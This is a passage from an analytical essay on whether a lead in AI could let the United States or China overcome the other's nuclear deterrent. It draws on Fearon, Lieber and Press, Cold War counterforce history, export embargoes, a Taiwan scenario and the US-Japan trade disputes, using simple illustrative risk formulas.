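Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a disarming strike. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre unpredictably, or weapons that go partway into orbit and can change course on the way down. An attacker worried that an AI might hijack its signals to the missiles can load their instructions before launch and send no signals afterwards, though Fearon accepts that this would be dangerous.

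Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon asks why they could not bring in a small nuclear device. A state could also send one towards a port in an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Fearon considers the objection that AGI would detect all such attempts, but seems sceptical.

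These alternatives show that deterrence would be hard to abolish, but bombs hidden near foreign cities would be vulnerable to theft, accidents and misunderstandings. If the United States made missiles useless, it might face a more dangerous Chinese deterrent than it does now.

### North Korea

Fearon uses North Korea to show that secure deterrence makes a country's relative size matter less for preventing invasion. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's, about 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon argues that they don't make an invasion more feasible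 as long as some North Korean weapons would survive.

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a republished version of their *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Lalwani start from the economic gap. They put the US economy at almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, not counting South Korea. They attribute most of Washington's difficulty in getting its way with Russia and North Korea to those countries' nuclear arsenals.

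China's advantage of about 9% from the 10-and-20 deal looks small beside these ratios. If a country with an economy a thousand times larger than North Korea's cannot safely invade it, an extra 9% will not help China invade the United States. Even if AI made one country's economy ten times the size of the other's, the country with the smaller economy could still destroy the other's cities.

### Crises as auctions

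Nuclear powers can still fight each other or come close to it. Fearon compares a great-power crisis before nuclear weapons existed to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, in the extreme case, by using a few nuclear weapons. The side willing to bid more gets its way. Winter-Levy makes the same distinction, between a "balance of power" and a "balance of nerves".

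A small calculation, again made up for illustration, shows how far this departs from ordinary strength. Suppose a government values getting its way in a crisis at v, and nuclear war would cost it D. If it stands firm and there is a chance r of nuclear war, it can expect (1 − r)v − rD, compared with nothing if it backs down. It will stand firm as long as

r < v/(v + D)

If D, the loss from nuclear war, is 1,000 for both sides and the dispute is worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China, the United States will accept a risk of up to about 1% and China up to about 3%. China can therefore prevail by running a risk the United States will not accept, whichever has the better army. The formula does not include the size of each economy, though a richer country may have more to lose and so a higher D. If AI raised China's D from 1,000 to 1,200, China would accept a risk of only about 2.4%.

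The formula would also give different results for different disputes. Washington would care far more than Beijing about a threat to Hawaii, and Beijing would care more about a threat to the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. This makes Winter-Levy and Lalwani's upper limit on coercion more exact. A richer rival can push until it reaches something the other side values enough to outbid it.

The formula leaves out the conventional military balance, which Fearon does not dismiss. He says only that the balance of interests becomes at least as important. Conventional strength can decide which side has to raise the risk of nuclear war. The United States would have to choose whether to escalate if Chinese forces had already taken Taiwan, while China would face that choice if its forces had failed to land. An AI lead that helped one side win the early fighting would therefore leave the other to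 choose whether to escalate. Such a lead would matter a good deal in a dispute that both sides cared about equally.

### Why productivity does not become territory

Fearon finds difficulties in both steps by which the winner of an AI race might overwhelm everyone else, turning ideas into military strength and using that strength to control territory. Many people who worry about such a race imagine that the winner's economy would grow fast enough to make this possible.

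An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a country would still have to build the factories, agree on budgets, train the units and settle many disputes between organisations with different interests. This work takes time, which gives a rival a chance to copy or respond. Fearon expects the largest military benefit to go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, and he thinks that depends more on politics and administration than on the quality of the AI.

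Rapid AI progress could weaken this part of his argument more than the nuclear part. A sufficiently capable AI could run much of a factory and shorten many of the delays he describes, though it could not by itself settle who should pay for the new weapons or which military service should control them. The nuclear part does not depend on how long the delays last, because a country cannot occupy a nuclear power without risking nuclear retaliation against its own cities, however productive its arms industry becomes.

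Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They find that the advantage would be decisive only if the superintelligence could also undermine nuclear deterrence. In their example, the United States might well win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing one major city to do so. Anyone who expects the winner of the AI race to rule the world therefore has to explain how it would overcome the loser's nuclear deterrent.

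AI could still help armies take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, or places that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Fearon mentions the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

On balance, he expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. He adds that if each side suspected the other of having hacked its systems, both would be less sure that any complicated operation would work, and so less eager to start one. He says this is only a guess. If just one side could find and remove the other's hackers, it could have a large advantage for a while.

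### Safe but poor

North Korea has survived, but its weakness has still harmed it. Its people are among the poorest in Asia, and its government has little influence over world trade, technology or the behaviour of other countries. Its nuclear weapons deter an invasion but have not stopped other governments from imposing sanctions, which have made it poorer even though they have largely failed to change its policy. Similarly, if the United States or China gained a large lead in AI, it might be unable to make the other obey but still able to do it considerable harm.

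The example is also weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it appears. Nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China and could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, a danger Fearon also mentions. Nuclear weapons probably made an invasion even less attractive, but they cannot explain all of the country's security.

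The evidence on coercion has a similar weakness. Winter-Levy argued that technology does not translate easily into political control, pointing out that the United States also failed to impose its will on Vietnam and the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. But neither opponent had nuclear weapons. If strong countries often fail to coerce weak ones, Washington's failures with Pyongyang may owe less to nuclear weapons than the comparison suggests. The case that nuclear weapons deter invasion is stronger, since the United States invaded Afghanistan and overthrew its government in 2001 but has never tried that with a nuclear power.

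### Which fears remain?

If both countries keep a secure second strike, neither has much reason to fear that the other will use a larger gain from AI to invade its homeland, overthrow its government or take anything else it would run a serious nuclear risk to keep. In Grieco's formula, the part of k that comes from fear of conquest should be close to zero. That holds even for a very lopsided deal, because the defender does not need to match its rival's economy to deter it.

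A rival's gain from AI matters more when it threatens the nuclear arsenal itself. If the United States and China shared AI for discovering drugs, American security would hardly change even if China benefited twice as much. But sharing AI for detecting submarines could alarm the side whose submarines were easier to find, even if both countries gained equally, because that side might become less able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The two countries' total gains do not measure that risk.

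Deterrence protects a country's interests abroad much less than its own territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They expect a country with much better AI to win more proxy wars, and doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

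This affects the two countries unequally. The United States has promised to defend allies thousands of kilometres away, many of them close to China, so it has more overseas commitments at risk if the conventional balance shifts. China's most contested claims are near its own coast, where its conventional forces are strongest and it can more plausibly claim to care most. The United States might therefore lose a great deal in Asia if China led in military AI, even with no American city in danger of occupation. An American lead might deny China control of Taiwan, which it wants very much, without threatening the mainland.

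A rival's progress can also force a country to spend money and take risks to keep its deterrent secure. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect governments that feel less safe to build more warheads, drive their missile trucks faster and let lower-ranking officers launch. They warn that these steps can preserve the second strike but also make accidental launches more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that are confident in their forces, by contrast, to have less reason to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation.

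That confidence depends on leaders' beliefs as well as on engineering. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do. Even if the Chinese arsenal were secure, officials in Beijing would treat an American gain as dangerous if they feared that American AI was about to expose the arsenal.

Income, jobs, technical standards and influence over other governments depend very little on whether a country can be invaded. In the undergraduate thesis *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, Alex Lombard argues that rivalry among nuclear powers moves into economics because nuclear weapons protect a state from military defeat, while nothing gives it comparable protection from economic pressure. A government that is quite sure it will never be invaded can still have reasons to reject a deal that leaves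 its rival with the better chip industry.

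## Why did nuclear-armed rivals go on competing for relative power?

The Cold War is the longest test of the theory that secure deterrence makes governments worry less about relative gains, and at first sight the theory fails. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) sets out the expected effects of the nuclear revolution. Once two rivals both have a secure second strike, they should lose interest in arms races, compete less for allies and strategic territory, and reach economic agreements more easily.

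From the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being struck first. The Soviet stockpile still grew from roughly 6,000 nuclear warheads in 1965 to roughly 40,000 in 1986. Both governments kept arming allies and friendly movements around the world, and the West restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc until it collapsed. Critics of the theory accept that no two nuclear powers have fought a major war, but they ask why governments that seemed safe from conquest continued to compete as if they were not.

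### Why stalemate may not be secure

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argue that nuclear-armed rivals kept competing for relative power because nuclear stalemate, in which neither side can win a nuclear war, is hard to reach and may not last. Even while it lasts, they argue, it may not deter a conventional attack.

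Stalemate is hard to reach because a country's first few nuclear weapons make it a target. Once war breaks out, the enemy has a strong reason to destroy them and, while there are few, a fair chance of succeeding. The Soviet Union could count on retaliating only from about 1962, thirteen years after its first nuclear test, according to the chronology that Craig and Amadae (2021) take from the book in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*. While the Soviet force was still small, American war plans relied on a deliberate nuclear attack to destroy it, according to The Hamiltonian's *The Nuclear Bubble*. Lieber and Press think the small arsenal made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have greatly increased the damage to the Soviet Union in a war. If the United States and China both already have a secure second strike, they no longer face this problem.

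To keep its nuclear weapons secure, a state can harden their sites, hide them, or have too many to destroy, but new technology can weaken each method. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that two American warheads aimed at a Russian missile silo had about a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. If Russia had 100 silos, about 21 would have survived the earlier attack and about 4 would survive the later one. Four missiles could still do terrible damage, but a Russian planner would want to counter the trend. The Soviet Union faced this problem in the 1980s and began moving missiles from silos to mobile launchers.

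Lieber and Press point out that a richer adversary can spend more on finding and destroying weapons, so its growth may threaten a nuclear stalemate that looks solid today. A government that expects to protect its arsenal for decades therefore has some reason to mind when its rival grows faster, even if it is in no danger this year.

Their remaining argument is that to deter a conventional attack, a weaker state has to convince a stronger one that it would use nuclear weapons if it were losing, even though that would invite nuclear retaliation. Its arsenal has to survive repeated attacks during the war and still be able to inflict more damage. NATO expected to be outnumbered in Europe, so it planned to use nuclear weapons first if its armies were failing, and the United States kept thousands of short-range nuclear weapons there for that purpose. NATO also kept buying tanks and aircraft, which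 suggests that its governments did not trust the nuclear threat alone to deter an attack.

### American counterforce

American planning for counterforce attacks on Soviet nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a superpower seeking an advantage instead of accepting stalemate. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green found that American intelligence had tracked submarines and mobile missiles much better than most specialists believed. The US Navy planned to use this ability in the 1980s. Its strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow during a crisis or early in a war, according to Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (2005).

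In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green explains why American leaders wanted such forces, based on about 20,000 pages of documents, mostly from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. According to *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), he argues that leaders saw the nuclear balance as delicate and expected rewards for shifting it even if they never escaped stalemate. A Soviet government unsure about its future ability to retaliate might start fewer crises, shift spending from threatening others to protecting its own weapons, or give way on political questions. American allies might also feel safer.

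In 1976 a State Department assessment predicted that a planned new missile would let the United States destroy nearly 90% of Soviet strategic warheads in a first strike in the mid-1980s. It called this a reasonably close approximation of a disarming strike. That description is questionable, because the remaining tenth would still have been hundreds of warheads.

Green also found that Washington used arms control to compete. The Soviet Union was good at building large numbers of missiles and the United States was better at making them accurate, so American negotiators tried to limit numbers but not quality. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder. An agreement between nuclear rivals therefore does not prove that they have stopped caring about relative gains, since each may sign because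 it expects the limits to hurt the other more.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, reviewing the book, reasoned that if either side can shift the nuclear balance by trying harder, and the shift has political effects, then the contest is partly economic and the richer side has an advantage. On this account, a rival's larger gain matters even when nobody expects a war.

### What is partial protection worth?

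Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, accepted part of Green's evidence and conceded, "somewhat reluctantly", that the Soviet Union had some reason to doubt its future ability to retaliate, a possibility the theory had not allowed for. But he pointed out that each superpower remained able to destroy the other, and he doubted that a partial escape from stalemate was worth much.

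Strategists call such a partial escape damage limitation, which means reducing but not eliminating the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war. Its value depends on what else is at stake. In the earlier crisis example, where nuclear war would cost each side 1,000 and the dispute was worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China, the United States would accept a risk of nuclear war of about 1% and China about 3%.

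If counterforce halved the American loss to 500, the United States would accept a risk of about 2%, still less than China would accept. To accept as much risk as China, it would have to cut the loss to about 333, and a country that had suffered a third of the destruction of an all-out nuclear war would hardly feel it had won. If the dispute were worth 30 to both, however, any reduction would give Washington an advantage. Glaser expects the advantage to be small in practice because the surviving weapons could do damage far out of proportion to the stakes. Green replies that Glaser considers only crises and leaves out the peacetime benefits, such as making the Soviet Union spend more on protecting its forces.

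Both can be right, because a partial advantage may be nearly useless in a showdown and still help a government that wants to exhaust its rival. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press draw a more competitive conclusion and recommend that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Following that advice would give other countries more reason to fear American technological gains, including those in AI.

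### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Cold War policy closest to the present dispute over AI was an embargo. The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 and ran it from Paris until 1994. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country normally needed the others' consent. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anybody, so each government had to enforce the rules itself.

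An embargo gives up an absolute gain to deny a rival a larger one. If selling a machine would earn a Western company 1 and be worth 5 to the Soviet Union, refusing the sale is the same choice as taking the earlier step, in which the United States lost 1 and China lost 5. On Grieco's formula, a government refuses the sale once k exceeds 0.25.

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke export rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for shaping submarine propellers. The machines cost about $17 million, and American officials said regaining the ability to track the quieter submarines would cost billions. Specialists still disagree about how much the sale contributed, since Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before it. The sale still angered American officials. Quieter submarines made the Soviet second strike more secure, which should have been harmless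 if the United States had accepted mutual vulnerability. But the US Navy wanted to be able to find those submarines, partly to protect its own ships and partly to threaten the Soviet deterrent.

Washington did not treat every product this way. President Ronald Reagan ended an embargo on grain sales in 1981, while his administration tried to tighten technology controls. The next year he tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments refused and he gave up within months. Grieco expected k to rise when a partner could easily turn its gains into power. Consistent with this, American officials worried much more about machine tools than about wheat. The Europeans, who would have lost more business, were also less willing to accept losses to deny the Soviet Union a gain.

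The CoCom embargo is weaker evidence than its long life suggests. It began before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike, so only its survival after the mid-1960s is evidence of how rivals behave under mutual vulnerability. The United States also gave up little by maintaining it. Trade with the Soviet Union seldom made up much more than 1% of American foreign trade, partly because of the embargo and partly because a planned economy had little to sell. Forgoing such small gains does not show that a government would forgo large ones. The United States and China trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year even after their tariff wars, and could gain far more from AI than the superpowers could have gained from machine tools, so they would give up much more by refusing to cooperate.

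### Was the competition a mistake?

The historical objection assumes that because states competed for decades, they had good reasons to do so. Craig and Amadae reject that assumption. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought for a decade to save South Vietnam. Its leaders defended both policies as strategic necessities, but most historians now regard them as errors. Craig and Amadae also distinguish what planners prepared from what leaders did. American officers drew up plans to win a nuclear war, but in the Berlin and Cuban crises American presidents made large concessions to avoid one, even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

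An arms race can also serve domestic interests by bringing jobs, money and influence to companies, armed services and members of Congress. Craig and Amadae admit that it would be very hard to prove that such interests caused the competition, and claim only that Lieber and Press have not ruled this out. Glaser goes further, arguing that military leaders shaped arms control because the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty they opposed.

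Green has the better evidence on who made the decisions. The documents repeatedly show presidents and their civilian advisers choosing counterforce for themselves. Under President Jimmy Carter, the Air Force was even willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets if it could keep a new bomber. But the documents do not show that the civilians chose well. Glaser notes that they rarely asked how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack, or how Moscow would respond to new American weapons that would take years to deploy.

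The United States also misjudged the Soviet Union. In 1976 a panel called Team B reviewed American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the panel influenced official estimates, which came to include the judgment that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Documents from Soviet archives later showed that the Americans had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so some of the competition in the following decade was a response to a danger that did not exist.

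China also poses a problem for the view that nuclear rivals must compete. For decades it kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese strategy, suggests that a book on Chinese nuclear policy might be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*, and Green admits that the case puzzles him. China has since changed course. In 2022 the Pentagon expected it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, and Press thinks it is building a force that could assure an attacker's destruction. The theory of the nuclear revolution can explain this buildup fairly easily if Beijing is only making sure that some of its weapons would survive an American attack, but it would have more trouble if China wanted the ability to disarm the United States.

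### Planning for the possible or the probable

Some of this disagreement comes from two different ideas of prudence. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Brooks distinguished realists who expect states to plan for any possible harm from those who expect states to plan according to how likely the harm is. In the first view, a state puts military security ahead of prosperity whenever the two conflict, because any rival might attack one day. In the second, it weighs the danger against the cost of guarding against it, and may accept a small military risk for a large economic gain.

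Suppose an AI deal would bring the United States a gain of 10 units but might eventually help China disarm the country, a loss of 1,000 units. A government that weighs the loss by its probability would sign if it thought the chance of disarmament was below 1%, while one that plans for whatever is possible would refuse at any chance above zero.

Secure deterrence can make a disarming strike very unlikely, but not impossible. It should therefore change the behaviour of a government that plans for probable threats, but have little effect on one that plans for any possible threat. The superpowers seem to have done some of both. They traded grain and signed arms treaties, but they also spent heavily to guard against attacks that neither seems to have been planning. Brooks thought that planning for the probable explained more of what states do. If he was right, evidence about how hard it is to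 disarm a nuclear power should matter to AI policy. If states plan mainly for what is possible, more evidence will not help much.

### Taiwan and limited war

A state may have sound reasons to care about conventional strength even if its nuclear arsenal is perfectly secure. In 1965 the strategist Glenn Snyder suggested that two rivals sure that neither can win an all-out nuclear war may feel freer to start a smaller war. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized positions on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake them, mostly with artillery, infantry and aircraft, but did not send its ground forces across the line. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the war small, but they did not prevent it, and conventional strength still affected its course.

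Taiwan is the likeliest place for the United States and China to fight such a war. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and has left open whether it would fight for it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that control of Taiwan is worth 30 to Beijing, and that it expects to lose 5 in a conventional war and another 1,000 if the war turns nuclear. If it wins with probability p and the chance of nuclear war is r, attacking pays on average if

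30p − 5 − 1,000r > 0

| Chance of nuclear war (r) | Chance of winning needed before attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 17% |
| 1% | more than 50% |
| 2% | more than 83% |
| 2.5% or more | no chance is high enough |

If Beijing thought the chance of nuclear war was 1%, an improvement in military AI that raised its chance of winning from 40% to 60% could make a war it would otherwise avoid seem worth the risk. If it thought the chance was 2.5%, the same improvement would not change its decision. A lead in military AI therefore matters most when leaders believe they can keep a war limited, and a very stable nuclear balance may encourage that belief.

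Rivals may be wrong to believe that a conventional war between them would stay conventional. Avey stresses inadvertent escalation, in which leaders lose control of events or conventional attacks unintentionally weaken the enemy's nuclear forces. American strikes on missile bases or command posts in China might weaken China's nuclear forces even if Washington wanted only to stop an invasion. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), also expect that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe. These dangers are a reason for caution, but each side may hope that the other fears them more.

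The defender can also influence p. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the United States and its partners could protect their conventional missiles in the western Pacific much as nuclear powers protect their arsenals, by spreading them among mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. He adds that having time to build these forces, or access to the same AI as the attacker, would help the defender. A Chinese lead in AI would worry Washington less if American forces were already hard to find.

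All this limits how far secure deterrence can reduce k. AI that improves targeting or the control of large numbers of drones could substantially change each side's odds in a conflict over Taiwan, so the United States has reason not to share it with China even when neither country fears being invaded itself.

### How much AI does a secure arsenal need?

If an arsenal stays secure only because its owner keeps adapting it, the owner may need good AI to keep up. Lalwani and Winter-Levy thought the owner could manage with weaker AI than the attacker's. Pimpale is more worried, on grounds of cost.

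Pimpale asks what one side must spend to cancel a weapon the other side adds. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The side building missiles can then force its rival to spend ten times as much to keep up. But if AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, missile defence would start to make sense. Pimpale thinks AI could similarly cut the cost of searching for hidden weapons, because so much of the cost of military hardware is design, testing and paperwork.

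By his own numbers, a lagging country is in a better position than this suggests. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of about ten. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. But if the lagging country's AI could halve the cost of its missiles, each one would still cost half as much as stopping it. In this example, the leader comes out ahead only if AI cuts its costs by a factor more than ten times its rival's. The lagging country therefore needs AI good enough to keep that ratio below ten, which is much easier than reaching the frontier.

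*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, reaches a similar conclusion from the pace of military technology, which advanced slowly enough in the Cold War for each side to repair its defences in time. Had the United States fielded modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it might have been strongly tempted to strike. The essay argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which helps only if it has the AI and industry to use it. China has both, so the essay predicts that it will keep its deterrent even if the United States reaches AGI first. The essay is less optimistic about Russia, which has an enormous arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI.

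The essay also describes how a leading country might wear down a nuclear rival without attacking its arsenal. The United States might build up overwhelming conventional strength around Taiwan, damage Chinese industry with deniable cyberattacks, and make one small demand after another. The plan's weakness, which the essay acknowledges, is that nobody can tell in advance which demand would go too far. The essay's suggestion that AI might persuade Chinese leaders to give way is much more speculative, and they would have their own AI advisers.

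Goldstein and Salib are undecided about whether AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons are old technology, and that missiles can run on the kind of electronics engineers understood in the 1950s. A country without advanced AI could also let more people order a launch, or automate retaliation as the Soviet Union did, though both measures are dangerous.

The Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in electronics for decades, and the US Navy could often track its submarines. It kept its ability to retaliate by relying on other weapons while it improved the submarines. It had years to do this, and AI might give a lagging country less time. China is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was, because its best AI models are only months behind American ones, but it needs more than good models to build submarines and satellites.

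A country's sensitivity to relative gains in AI should therefore depend on how close it is to losing the ability to protect its arsenal. If China is far from that point, it can let the United States gain more without much danger, but if it is close, even a small American gain could be alarming. A US government content with mutual vulnerability would have its own reason not to push China that far, while one that wanted damage limitation, as the Cold War administrations did, might try to. Chinese officials who see Washington restrict chip sales cannot be sure which kind of government they are facing.

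### What leaders believe

Nobody knows exactly where that point lies, so leaders will have to guess, and Mueller's emphasis on their expectations matters most here. He examines the danger of a preventive attack, in which a state uses force, sabotage or cyberattacks against a rival's laboratories, data centres or chip factories to stop it from getting too far ahead. Leaders would launch one only if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that falling behind threatened their state's survival or its standing as a great power, and that an attack was worth the risk.

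Timing makes mistakes more likely. Pimpale lists sabotage of training runs and supply chains as an option for a country that is falling behind, but says it would work only before the leader had trained the systems that mattered. A government might therefore have to act on a forecast, because by the time it had proof, it might be too late. In the Team B episode, American analysts misjudged even missiles that they could photograph from satellites, and it is harder to observe what a rival's unreleased AI can do.

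Mueller does not think such an attack is inevitable. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then copy what they could and try to put it to better use. He sorts the ways of preventing an attack into making the targets harder to damage, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the other side or rewarding it for holding back. Reassurance could include openness about AI projects or an agreement to share some of the technology. To protect itself, the United States might then offer China the larger share of a deal, because China would have less reason to sabotage American AI if it expected to benefit from it.

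## What can the United States or China lose by falling behind in AI if neither can be conquered?

In 1993 the journal *International Security* published an exchange about primacy, the position of a state that is clearly more powerful than any other. Many Americans then saw Japan as their main economic rival, but Japan was an ally without nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone expected the two countries to fight. In the past, primacy had mainly provided safety, since the strongest state had the best chance of winning a war. In *International Primacy*, Jervis (1993) doubted that it was still worth pursuing among rich states that do not expect to fight each other.

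In *Why International Primacy Matters*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993) thought primacy obviously mattered, though he granted that people might have forgotten why. He argued that power lets a state shape the world to suit its interests and values, and that economic strength becomes the most important source of power when major states are unlikely to fight. He described Japan's trade strategy as economic warfare.

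In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz accepted that nuclear weapons had weakened the link between wealth and military power. A country with less than half the output of the leading economy could compete militarily if it wanted only to deter attack, and the leader could not use its wealth to dominate other great powers. But he expected economic and technological competition to intensify because great powers could no longer gain much from each other by force.

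Waltz gave four reasons why a government that worries less about war would not worry less about its economic rank. Anarchy remains, so each state still has to look after its own position. Technical and economic advances build on one another, so a small lead today becomes a larger one later. More productive countries have more influence on events even when nobody uses force. And because nobody knows what the future will require, a government has reason to build up resources it may need.

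Waltz cited an informal poll by Robert Reich, who asked six groups to choose between two futures. In one, the American economy would grow by 25% over ten years and Japan's by 75%. In the other, they would grow by 10% and 10.3%. Only the economists chose the first, and they did so unanimously. The other groups chose the second, which would have left Americans with 12% less income than the first. Waltz thought these groups understood international politics better than the economists did.

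The forecasts behind these fears were badly wrong. Waltz quoted a projection that by 2010 output per person would reach $31,000 in Japan and only $19,000 in the United States, in 1975 dollars. A commentary in the *Los Angeles Times* (1995) described Japan as poised to take international supremacy from the United States, and noted that its national product had briefly come within 0.2% of America's when the yen peaked. Japan then stagnated, and its economy is now about a seventh the size of America's. Waltz's point about compounding is mathematically sound, but it helps a government only if that government can tell which lead will last.

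### What the United States did about Japan

Michael Mastanduno examined three US disputes with Japan in his 1991 article *Do Relative Gains Matter?* The first was over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that the two governments had agreed in 1988 to develop from the American F-16. Members of Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would use what it learned from the project to build airliners. The administration of George H. W. Bush reopened the agreement, withheld some sensitive software and obtained a firmer promise that American companies would get about 40% of the production work.

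In a dispute over satellites, Washington threatened trade sanctions because Japanese government agencies were buying from Japanese companies to help a young industry. Japan agreed in 1990 to let foreign companies compete for most of these purchases. In the third dispute, over high-definition television, electronics companies and some officials wanted public money for an American system because they feared that Japan would take over the markets for the televisions and the chips inside them. The administration refused because its leading economic officials did not think the government should choose which industries to support.

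American officials therefore acted on a fear of Japan's gains in two cases, while in the third, television, their beliefs about the role of government prevailed. The first two cases don't show how much officials cared about the gap itself, because American companies stood to lose sales in both, and a government that cared only about American income might have done the same. The television case also shows that a government can do nothing and lose little. In 1990 an American company proposed an all-digital system, which soon made Japan's older analogue technology obsolete.

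Japan guarded its position in a similar way. In *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy*, Heginbotham and Samuels (1998) argued that Japan treated technological and economic security as a central aim of policy, and only partly for military reasons. Japan was more sensitive to relative gains in its dealings with the United States and Western Europe than with China, although the United States was its most important military ally. If fear of attack had been the main reason, one would expect Japan to have been more sensitive to China's gains.

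The United States and China consider each other military threats, but much of what they compete over resembles these older disputes. A RAND report found that great-power competition focused on status, prosperity, technological advantage and regional influence. Each harm that a rival's lead in AI might bring could be an absolute loss, meaning the lagging country ends up worse off than before, or it could mean only that the country gained less than its rival.

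### Profits and industries that stay where they start

The nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List, whom Waltz discusses at length, distinguished between what a country can buy now and what it will be able to produce later. He warned that the United States would never develop its own industries if American farmers got all their manufactured goods cheaply from England.

Paul Krugman later gave an example of how an industry's location can depend on which country's company enters first. Suppose the world has room for only one maker of a large airliner. A company that builds it alone earns 100, but if an American and a European company both build it, each loses 5. If the American company starts first, the European one stays out. Now suppose European governments offer their company a subsidy of 10. It will make money even if both companies build the airliner, so it goes ahead. The American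 company expects to lose 5 if it competes, so it stays out, and Europe gets the 100 that the United States would have earned.

That is an absolute loss to the United States. An American government would mind it even if it cared nothing about European income.

High training costs give early leaders in AI an advantage, but customers can often switch models in an afternoon, and companies can download and study a rival's published weights. Chip manufacturing is much harder to move because it depends on factories, suppliers and engineers that have gathered in one place over decades. Leads in chipmaking can still be lost. Intel stopped making memory chips in 1985 under pressure from Japanese companies, and by the early 1990s Samsung of South Korea had become the largest producer. The United States did well in other kinds of chips, but most memory production stayed in East Asia.

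A rival's progress can also lower a country's income through prices. In 2004 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that if China became better at making the goods that the United States exported, Americans could become permanently poorer because they would gain less from trade. In his model, the United States cannot end up worse off than it would be with no trade. Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated in 2018 that Americans' total gains from trade were between 2% and 8% of national income. A country that lost all of its gains from trade could still gain overall if AI raised its own productivity by more.

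Some people lose more than national totals show. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. A government may fear similar job losses in software or professional services even if the country as a whole would gain.

### Control of supply bottlenecks

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a government can use trade and communications networks as weapons. Networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

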